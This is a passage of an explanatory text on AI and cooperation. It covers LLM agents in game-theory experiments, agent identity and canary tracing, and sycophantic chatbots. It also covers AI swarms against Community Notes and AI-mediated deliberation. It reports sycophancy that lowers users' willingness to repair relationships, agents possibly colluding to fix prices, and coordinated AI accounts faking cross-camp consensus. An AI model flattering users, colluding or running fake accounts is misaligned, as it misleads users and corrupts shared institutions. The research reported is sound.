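The two traders in the Prisoner's Dilemma show how a contract works. Each got 3 if both shipped and 1 if neither did. If only one shipped, that trader got 0 and the other got 5. A contract between them could require anyone who fails to ship to pay the other 3.

| | Second trader ships | Second trader keeps |
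|---|---|---|
| First trader ships | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| First trader keeps | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Shipping is now the first trader's better choice whatever the second trader does. If the second trader ships, the first gets 3 by shipping and 5 − 3 = 2 by keeping the goods. If the second trader keeps the goods, the first gets 0 + 3 = 3 by shipping and 1 by keeping them, because the two payments cancel out.

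The contract creates no wealth, since the total in each cell doesn't change. Unlike the guild's penalty, it compensates the victim. A trader who ships gets 3 whatever the other does, and so doesn't need to trust anyone.

Any payment above 2 would be enough if the cheat always had to pay it. As with the guild's penalty, the chance of enforcement matters, so a payment of 3 works only if the victim can collect it more than two thirds of the time.

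### One theorem and very different scores

Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in principle, selfish players can use any of the four mechanisms to sustain an outcome that is better for everyone than a given Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, such as both traders keeping their goods. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough. The proofs all use the same kind of strategy, in which players follow a plan that produces the better outcome as long as everyone else does, and return to the old equilibrium if anyone breaks it.

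For reputation, the theorem covers only the version with the fuller history. Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result for the version in which agents see only a partner's own record, where players may rely on threats that they would not want to carry out. The theorem also does not rule out mutual defection. As in the traders' repeated game, agents that all expect defection still have reason to defect, so cooperation depends on whether they find the better equilibrium.

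Each score below is an average across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
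| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts and mediation did well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. A model that drafts a useless contract can still vote for a better one, and agents usually accepted the winning proposal. Mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even when delegating would have benefited them.

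The last column comes from a simulation of what might happen if users kept switching to the agents that earned most. All the models start with equal shares of the population, and the shares of the better earners grow over 1,000 steps. Selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated without a mechanism, but made cooperation almost universal when there was one.

This result is reassuring for anyone who expects competition between agents to erode cooperation, but it has limited generality. The models do not learn or change during the simulation, so the improvement comes from the decline of models that handled a mechanism badly. A developer might well build an agent to exploit a contract system, but the six players did not include one.

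### Why reputation did badly

Reputation's low scores are a concern because agents on an open network will often meet strangers. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. Under reputation, an agent must read a history, use it to guess what will happen next, and then decide how to respond.

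Some of the results support this. The fuller history lowered scores, although in theory it should have helped. In a second model's analysis of the reasoning behind the decisions, 58% of cases under reputation showed uncertainty about the other players' intentions, far more than under any other mechanism. Shortening the histories improved cooperation. Making a further round less likely also improved it, although in theory this should have weakened it. This suggests that the agents were not weighing the future as the theory assumes.

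Tewolde also points out that nobody gave the agents a shared norm for judging the histories. Nowak and Sigmund's simple scoring had the same weakness. The models defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. An agent that had defected only to punish a cheat could therefore expect punishment from its next partner, and one defection could start a chain of them. An agent could use the fuller history to tell a justified defection from an unprovoked one, but only if it knew the norm.

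A shared norm would not explain all of the models' behavior. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Many also defected in the first round, when there was no history to misread.

The results behind this average differ widely between games. When the results for each game are converted to the same scale, the simpler version of reputation achieved about two thirds of the possible gain in the Trust Game, but only 17% in the contribution game and 4% in the Traveler's Dilemma. These results do not support a general claim that reputation fails to work on AI agents.

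### Cooperation between similar agents

Many software agents run on the same model, which gives them a possible basis for cooperation that people mostly lack. If the two traders were certain to make the same choice, each would in effect be choosing between 3 for both and 1 for both. If they are only similar, let b be the probability that when one switches from shipping the goods to keeping them, the other does too. A trader who switches then gets 1 with probability b and 5 otherwise, an average of 5 − 4b. This is less than the 3 each gets when both ship if b is above 0.5, the same threshold as for δ.

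Philosophers dispute this reasoning. On a strictly causal view, each trader should still defect, however alike the two are, because one's choice does not cause the other's.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100%, before a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a similarity score of 80%, when it did so 70% of the time, but its cooperation fell to zero as the score rose further.

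The weak point of this approach is the similarity score. In a further test, five models behaved much the same whether they were told the score came from answers about moral dilemmas or from an unrelated test. Only two recognised that scores based on dice rolls and coin tosses were meaningless, and even those two sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100%. Models that judged similarity themselves, by reading one another's answers and explanations, tended to overestimate it.

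When Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores and let the models play, the models achieved between almost none and 80% of the possible gain, depending on the scoring method. Similarity could therefore rank near the top or bottom of the table. It is also easy to abuse, since a cheat who can forge a high score can persuade many agents to cooperate and then exploit them.

### What the games leave out

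These games have two or three players, a few options and payoffs that every player knows. Players can also transfer points freely, which isn't true of many things of value. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so their averages are more reliable than any single result.

The study also tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. Tewolde warns that the vote on proposals may have helped mediation and contracts, and that a reputation system with an explicit norm might do much better. The ranking is therefore a better guide to these designs than to contracts or reputation in general.

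Some participants can also do badly even when the average is high. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.450. In the contribution game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Claude's result varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also say that it was sometimes "overly nice" when contracts were available.

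The cooperation score leaves out people outside the game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, full cooperation means both sellers charge the top price, and the score doesn't count the effect on their customers. A mechanism that helps agents share a lake could also help them fix prices. Tewolde says evaluations need to account for who benefits and who loses. He is now studying whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without making collusion easier.

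### Names, records and liability

The experiments also assume that histories are accurate and that contracts enforce themselves. On an open network, an agent could cheat and come back under a new name, or break a contract when nobody knows whose agent it is. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose to address this with "agent infrastructure", technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents deal with others. They compare this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, and compare training an agent to behave well with giving a driver lessons.

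Liability depends on what they call identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. AI agents are not legal entities, so when an agent breaks the traders' contract, a person or company has to make the payment of 3. The link could also be evidence that the agent signed on their behalf. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only for legal action, or simply confirm that a real person is responsible.

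A reputation system needs an identifier for each running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same model can serve different owners and behave differently. Chan and colleagues describe an agent ID that carries information about one copy, such as certificates of what data it collects and which tools it may use. If the ID is also bound to a real identity, a cheat can't easily escape a bad record by creating new agents. This keeps q, the chance in the reputation model that a stranger knows your record, from falling.

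The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that a central body such as a government could issue the IDs and leave enforcement to the agents, which would refuse to deal with anyone who had no verifiable ID or had behaved badly. But IDs alone would not have made reputation work in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, because the agents already had accurate records of their partners and used them poorly. A working system would probably also need an agreed way to judge the records.

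Banks already verify their customers, and many online services require users to log in, which ties an agent's actions to an account. Chan and colleagues note that the account is often only a pseudonym, and that agents dealing directly with each other had no comparable system in 2025. Developers can attach identity information to an agent's output, but others can remove it.

Adoption is another obstacle. An agent ID is useful only if others recognise it, whereas a tool for halting an agent or undoing its mistakes helps a company even if no one else has installed it. Companies therefore have more reason to build controls for their own agents than to build the shared systems that cooperation between strangers depends on.

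By May 2026, researchers had tested a way to trace agents without registering them all in advance. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes planting a "canary", a distinctive marker, in content that an unknown agent will process. The company that runs the underlying model can then search for the marker and find the agent's owner. Simple verbal markers worked almost perfectly on real agents when nobody was trying to evade them. To resist evasion, the researchers put the marker in the meaning of the text, so that it survives paraphrasing and is hard to filter out without making the agent worse at its task. Tracing helps a victim find the person responsible after the harm is done. It does less for reputation, because it gives a stranger no record to consult before deciding whether to cooperate.

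## What does AI do to trust and norms in communities?

An AI system can change how its users treat each other even if it interacts with no one else. Examples include a car that steers itself around an obstacle and a chatbot that gives advice about a quarrel. Researchers have measured such effects in experiments with pairs and small groups. For large communities, they mostly have counts of questions, visits or ratings, which show that something changed but not always why.

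### Drivers who stop taking turns

People who keep meeting on a narrow road often take turns giving way. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested how driver assistance affects this habit. They paired up 300 people recruited online. In each of ten rounds, the two partners steered small robot cars towards each other along a single-lane road. Drivers earned up to $1.50 a round, and less the longer they took. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%.

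This is the game of Chicken. Suppose a driver gets 10 points for a clear run and loses 4 for swerving. If one driver swerves, that driver gets 6 and the other gets 10. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. Two drivers who take turns swerving average 8 each.

Some cars had autobraking, which stopped the car once in front of an obstacle and left the next move to the driver. Others had autosteering, which swerved both cars at the last moment. If the automatic swerve reduces each driver's payoff by only 1, two drivers who both go straight get 9 each. Going straight is then the better choice whatever the other driver does, and two drivers who both go straight do better than two who take turns.

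Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table shows the percentage of rounds in which pairs took turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 24.7 |
| Autobraking | 7.3 | 32.0 |
| Autosteering | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 5.3 | 5.3 |

When drivers could not message each other, autobraking made them more willing to give way. One driver yielded in 48.6% of rounds, compared with 34.6% with no assistance, because the pause gave people time to coordinate. With autosteering, one driver yielded in only 4.7% of rounds.

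Among pairs who could exchange messages, drivers with autosteering earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for those without assistance, and they crashed less often. But the habit of giving way disappeared, and people seem to value it for its own sake. Drivers were more satisfied with partners who had yielded to them, regardless of how much they themselves had earned.

Payoffs explain only part of the result. When cars had both systems, the automatic manoeuvre was slow enough that taking turns would again have given the highest payoff, yet few pairs took turns. Shirado and colleagues suggest that the drivers no longer felt they had a problem to solve together. Drivers without assistance sent a message 42.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those with autosteering, which fits that explanation.

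The effect also persisted after the autosteering was turned off. In a further test, 15 pairs drove five rounds with autosteering and then five without. After the switch, they gave way no more often than expected had the assistance stayed on. Because the test was short and the sample small, this is evidence of slow recovery, not permanent damage.

Later work points the same way. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had 120 pairs drive either physical robot cars or virtual ones. They found that people communicated and reciprocated more with the physical cars, but that autosteering made people more self-interested, and this effect was stronger.

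A machine could instead learn the norm. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) reports that AI becomes more compatible with people when it learns their social norms. In the experiment, 96 people played 3,456 rounds in pairs, with one person controlling a pedestrian and the other a car at a crossing. Players earned points for passing first, lost points for changing speed and received a penalty for collisions, so pairs did best by tacitly agreeing who should go first. The researchers extracted norms from the successful crossings. An AI that learned these norms would make the car a better partner for the pedestrian, but the finding doesn't show whether people would go on yielding to each other.

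### Bots that helped groups coordinate

Some earlier experiments had found that simple programs could improve how people dealt with each other. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for 230 games. Each game had 20 positions in a network, and each player chose one of three colours. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour, and everyone earned more if the group succeeded quickly. Players could see only their neighbours' colours.

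The players in this game all wanted the same outcome, but groups still got stuck. Sometimes two neighbours' colours clashed and no player could improve the situation by changing colour alone. To get the group unstuck, someone had to make a move that looked wrong based on their neighbours' colours.

The researchers replaced three of the players with bots. The bots usually picked whichever colour reduced clashes with their neighbours, but some chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. Bots with 10% randomness in the best-connected positions cut the median time to a solution from 232.4 to 103.1 seconds. Bots that never chose at random left people stuck for longer, while 30% randomness created too many new clashes. The benefit spread to pairs of people who had no link to a bot, and it held in a further experiment with 340 people when players knew about the bots.

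Only one of the nine combinations of bot randomness and position did significantly better than people alone, and that result comes from 20 games. With nine comparisons, one could be significant by chance, although an overall test indicated that the conditions differed. People grew less satisfied with their neighbours as the bots became more random, so a company that relied on user ratings might well remove the behaviour that helped.

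In the contribution games of the previous section, by contrast, a player can gain at the group's expense. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, placed bots in such a game with 1,024 people in 64 networks. With the most successful bots, which intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game, when it would normally decay. A bot can make cooperation more rewarding by influencing who is linked to whom, without persuading anyone. This influence also gives whoever programs the bot a good deal of power over other people's relationships, and the experiment did not test what happens if that person has aims other than cooperation.

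### Advice after a quarrel

These bots followed a few fixed rules, but language models can influence relationships through conversation. One concern is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. If sycophancy makes users less likely to apologize, it leaves cooperation more fragile, because apologies help partners get past a mistake.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how common sycophancy is. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

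They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who got the flattering version felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In the other two, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute, flattering replies reduced willingness to make repairs by 21% and 28%. Participants also wrote letters to the other party, and 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. This may be partly because the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

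Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The other chatbot disapproved of the user, so the gap combines the decrease from flattery with the increase from criticism. They had no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot, which set out several points of view without taking sides. In one test with 1,099 people, users blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, after a single flattering conversation than after a neutral one. The test didn't measure willingness to apologise, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that some of the gap in the earlier experiments came from the criticism.

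The same researchers also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom talked to an assigned chatbot every other day. Users of the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. Users of the flattering version spent as much time with other people as before, but they came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family as a source of advice. These differences are small, and the trial was short. If the effect continued to grow, people would have less reason to put effort into relationships where they sometimes hear that they are wrong.

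Companies have little commercial reason to make their chatbots less flattering. When 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them best.

Some legislators have proposed warning labels for chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people who discussed their own conflicts with a flattering chatbot. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but didn't reliably make them less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the conflict.

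The paper's title slightly overstates the result. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect worth detecting. For the two explicit warnings, three of the four estimates do not rule out a benefit slightly above that. A warning may therefore help a little, but a chatbot that disagrees when it should is likely to help more.

### Public questions and private answers

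Online communities also maintain shared goods. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public, is one of the largest. Ostrom's fisheries can collapse because people take too much. Reading an answer doesn't use it up, but a knowledge commons fails if people stop adding to it.

PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports counts from the site's own database.

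| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

Activity on the site had already fallen by 39% in the six years to 2022. ChatGPT came out in November of that year, and the number of questions then fell by 92% in three years. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, uses data from the site's official interface and also finds that the peak came long before generative AI. Programmers had complained for years about moderators closing their questions, which could have driven many away even without AI.

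The number of questions is measured, but the claim that chatbots caused the later fall is an inference from its timing and speed. The inference is strong because the decline became much steeper and chatbots answer the kind of question Stack Overflow was built for. Still, nobody can observe what would have happened without chatbots, so the share of the decline due to AI remains uncertain. The database also leaves out deleted questions and does not record how many people still read the old questions.

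A drop in questions may not matter if the missing ones were repeats. *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes Sharma and Li's analysis of about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. They called a question novel if its topic tags had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, novel questions rose by 3.9%, or roughly 1,672 a month. This suggested that people took routine problems to the chatbot and new ones to the site.

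That reassurance has not lasted. In July 2026, the site received 1,442 questions in total, fewer than the monthly increase in novel questions that Sharma and Li had found. Programmers presumably still run into new problems, but they now post hardly any of them there.

An individual programmer may be better off, because they get a quick answer and don't risk a rude reply. But a private conversation leaves no public record to help later readers with the same problem. People who answer questions also have fewer chances now to build a public reputation. As with the two traders, a better fallback makes cooperation harder to sustain. AI developers may eventually be worse off too, because they trained their models on sites like this one.

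The evidence on Wikipedia is weaker. According to PPC Land, human traffic fell by 8% over a year, while total visits rose because of automated programs that collect its text. Wikipedia recruits its volunteer editors from its readers, so a long decline in readership could eventually leave it with fewer editors, but the 8% fall doesn't show that this has happened.

### When writing is cheap and checking is not

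AI can also damage a commons by adding too much to it. Volunteers called maintainers look after most open-source software, which anyone can use and change, and check the reports and changes that strangers send in. Scientific journals similarly rely on unpaid reviewers. In both cases, the effort of writing a submission used to discourage people with nothing useful to say.

Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week, needs an hour to check a report, and receives ten reports, five of them useful. The maintainer can check every report and find all five. Now suppose 30 plausible but worthless machine-written reports also arrive, which took their senders almost no effort, and the maintainer can't tell which reports are useful without checking. In ten hours, the maintainer will find an average of 1.25 of the five useful reports.

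Maintainers can respond by accepting work only from people they already know. This protects their time, but newcomers then have no way to earn a good record. A small deposit, refunded if the report was made in good faith, would still let newcomers contribute, though it would put some burden on honest people with little money. Both remedies restore a barrier that AI has removed. This example is only an illustration, and the seriousness of the problem for a given project depends on how many bad reports it receives and how quickly someone can recognise them.

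### How Community Notes finds agreement

Algorithms can also help a community make better use of its members' judgement. In Community Notes, a system on the social network X, volunteers write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, a study of the system's public data, used 34.6 million ratings by 406,181 people.

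A simple vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. X instead uses what researchers call bridging-based ranking, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. As *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out, the algorithm predicts the rating that person u will give note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is how generous raters are on average, and i_u is how generous this rater usually is. The last term, for shared viewpoint, is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of the main divide and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint. X publishes a note only if i_n reaches 0.40.

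The algorithm infers who belongs to which camp from the ratings alone, by finding the values that best predict those ratings. It also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for i_n as for the viewpoint terms. As a result, it attributes a rating to viewpoint where it can and gives the note credit mainly for what viewpoint doesn't explain.

An example shows the difference from a vote. Count "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, let μ be 0.2, and suppose that all raters are equally generous. One camp has f_u = 1 and the other has f_u = −1. Ignoring the penalty, two notes might come out like this:

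| | Average rating, first camp | Average rating, second camp | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For note B, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 in the first camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 in the second. If the first camp supplies 80% of the ratings, B averages 0.74 and A averages 0.70, so B would win a vote. Under bridging, only A passes the threshold of 0.40.

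A note that pleases only one side never appears, so people have a reason to write notes that their opponents can accept. AI mediators serve a similar aim by drafting statements for divided groups.

Agreement between camps is not the same as truth, and an accurate note stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it. The algorithm also places people along only one dimension, which X has kept "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). A note could therefore satisfy both sides of the main political divide but seem unfair to people who are split over something else.

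*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes how a note with a low enough score can count against its author and anyone who rated it helpful. This discourages careless rating, but it also gives people a reason to rate a note according to how they expect it to score, whatever they think of it.

In 2025, X began to let AI programs submit notes, while people continued to rate them. The formula ignores who wrote a note, so one written by AI also needs support from both camps. AI programs could cover many more posts than volunteers can. But they could also produce more notes than people have time to rate, which would put raters in the same position as the maintainer with 40 reports.

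### Fake people and proof of personhood

Community Notes depends on its raters being real people with views of their own. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated data with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, in which some raters deliberately marked helpful notes down. The study found the system vulnerable even when these raters were a minority.

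AI makes it cheaper to create such raters. Researchers use the term AI swarm for a group of AI-run accounts that maintain separate identities over time and coordinate towards one goal. Older fake accounts were often easy to detect because they repeated the same message, whereas language models can give each account its own style and history. A swarm could also fake the agreement between opposing camps that bridging relies on. If half its accounts had built a record in one camp and half in the other, their agreement on a note would look like consensus between the camps.

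The damage could go beyond any single vote. Accounts that vouch for each other can fill a community with false records. This lowers q, the chance that a stranger knows your record, even for honest members. People may also start to doubt genuine agreement where no swarm is present.

One proposed response is the personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that each applicant is a person who has not already enrolled and gives them one credential. The holder can use cryptography to prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The site sees a pseudonym specific to that site, so it can limit each person to one account without learning who they are.

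A personhood credential reveals much less about a person than identity binding does, because it isn't meant to hold anyone liable. With credentials required, someone who wanted a thousand fake raters would have to recruit a thousand enrolled people. But a credential can't stop those people from renting it out, letting a chatbot write their posts, or rating dishonestly.

The risk to privacy depends heavily on who runs the system. The issuer learns who has enrolled, and a badly designed scheme could let it work with websites to trace a person's activity across them. A government might later demand this tracking even if the original design ruled it out. People without documents, or with good reason to avoid the authorities, could lose access to sites that require a credential. Having several competing issuers would reduce the power of each but make it easier for one person to collect several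 credentials, unless the issuers compared their records. Comparing records would bring back some of the tracking risk.

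## Can AI help people who disagree reach agreement?

Community Notes can find a note that opposing camps both accept, but only if somebody has already written it. A language model can draft a text for a divided group, based on what its members say. Researchers have tested this mainly as an aid to deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before a group decides. Several countries already deliberate through citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents study an issue and make recommendations. Assemblies are slow and expensive, and few people can take part at once.

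### A mediator that holds elections

The best-known system is the Habermas Machine. Its developers at Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published their tests of it in the journal *Science*. A group of about five people spends some 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

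1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. The machine produces four statements in this way.
5. The participants rank the four statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
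6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The numbers of statements come from the description of the machine in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026).

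The predicted election lets the machine discard weak drafts without asking people to read dozens of them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the developers removed parts of the system in turn, the predictions and the vote proved to contribute most to winning people's endorsement. The predicting model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, was small and dated but did better than a much larger general-purpose model without that training.

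Participants communicate only with the AI, never with each other, much as the parties to a dispute may meet a mediator in separate rooms.

### What changed in the groups

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. They also agreed with it more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for its greater length.

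The mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine compares with professionals. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

The researchers asked people before and after each discussion whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". They measured agreement within a group by subtracting the percentage on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger one. A group of five split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. Across three sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, the score rose by about 8 points on average. That is equivalent to one person in a group of five joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first set, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose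 from 22.8% to 38.6%.

In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their agreement did not change. An exploratory analysis found a similar convergence whether the machine or the human mediator had written the preferred statement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from working on a common text, which the machine can draft in seconds and a person in several minutes.

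Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one had no expert witnesses and no time set aside to establish facts.

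### How a minority can lose the vote

The researchers converted the opinions and statements into numbers to measure how much weight each side received. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so the critiques seem to have helped the minority.

Chooi and colleagues object that these are averages, and that the voting rule doesn't protect a minority in any particular group. The machine uses the Schulze rule, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats each of the others always wins. Suppose five people rank four statements as follows:

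| Statement | Rank given by three people | Rank given by the other two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 4th |
| B | 2nd | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd |
| D | 4th | 1st |

Statement A wins because it beats each of the other three by three votes to two, but few people would call it common ground, since two of the five voters think it is the worst of the four.

Chooi and colleagues propose a different test, which the economist Hervé Moulin devised in 1981. A coalition that makes up a share s of the group can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 1 − s of the candidates to it. The two people in the example are 40% of the group, so to block a statement they must prefer more than 60% of the candidates to it. They prefer B, C and D to A, which is 75%, so they can block A. The other three people need more than 40%. They prefer every other candidate to D, and they prefer A and B to C, so they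 can block both D and C, which leaves only B.

This gives a minority a guarantee in every discussion, but the guarantee depends on which drafts are available. If the language model writes mostly statements that suit one side, that side can block more of the other side's statements. Chooi and colleagues therefore say that designers must choose the source of drafts carefully. They tested their method only on preferences simulated by a language model. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues note that designers can replace the machine's voting rule, for example with one that gives minorities more weight.

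### AI in a live discussion

Later experiments put AI into live conversations, with less success. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided real money between charities after a five-minute online chat. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over where the total budget of $7,200 went. In the larger of two studies, 675 people held discussions with and without an AI facilitator, which either summarised what people had said or stepped in when it detected a problem, such as somebody not taking part.

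Neither version significantly increased agreement, although the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect. People still preferred having a facilitator. Their most common reason was that it made the discussion more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation.

The facilitator in this study joined a short chat, whereas the Habermas Machine drafted statements for a vote, so the earlier result may still hold. But the study shows that user satisfaction is poor evidence that a tool works. In a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related doubt, suggesting that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine because they thought it was more objective than it was.

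People who have not yet tried such a tool may be wary of it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Using AI to facilitate an assembly could therefore deter these people from joining, which would weaken the assembly's claim to represent the public.

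### How Polis maps opinions

Polis, the consultation platform, shows where people disagree and leaves them to decide what to do about it. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software treats each person's votes as a list of numbers, for example with 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement:

| | More bus lanes | Cheaper parking | Safer crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 |
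| Ben | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Carla | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Ana's list is the same as Ben's and differs from Carla's in two of three places. The software places people with similar lists close together on a map and then looks for clusters, here Ana with Ben and Carla with Dev. It also highlights statements that are popular in every cluster, such as the one about safer crossings. These patterns are obvious with four voters but not with thousands of voters and hundreds of statements.

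The clusters come from votes alone, so nobody has to decide in advance what the opposing sides are. But the method ignores the reasons people give, which often show where a compromise is possible. Chooi and colleagues add that it protects only the clusters it finds. A minority scattered across several clusters could object to a statement that Polis presents as common ground.

### A party and an assembly

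Some political organisations already use AI to collect and sort opinions. In Japan, the engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded a party called Team Mirai in 2025. It won a seat in the upper house that July and eleven in the lower house in February 2026, with almost 7% of the vote. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, a report on a workshop in Seoul, describes how the party develops policy with citizens. A citizen tells a chatbot about a problem, and the chatbot asks follow-up questions and drafts a policy proposal. The party receives the AI's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. If enough people support the proposal, it becomes official and the party's lawmakers may submit it to parliament.

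Many of the resulting bills are small and uncontroversial, such as one to extend HPV vaccination to men. The party takes no position on divisive issues. It puts them to a direct vote and acts only if there is consensus.

In Seoul, a team led by the political scientist Euiyoung Kim ran an assembly on climate policy with 50 randomly selected residents. Other citizens could send in opinions through an online platform, where AI helped them express themselves clearly. The AI then sorted the submissions to show which views were widely shared, and summarised them for the assembly. The 50 residents still deliberated themselves, but AI let them hear from a wider range of people.

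### Sending an agent to the meeting

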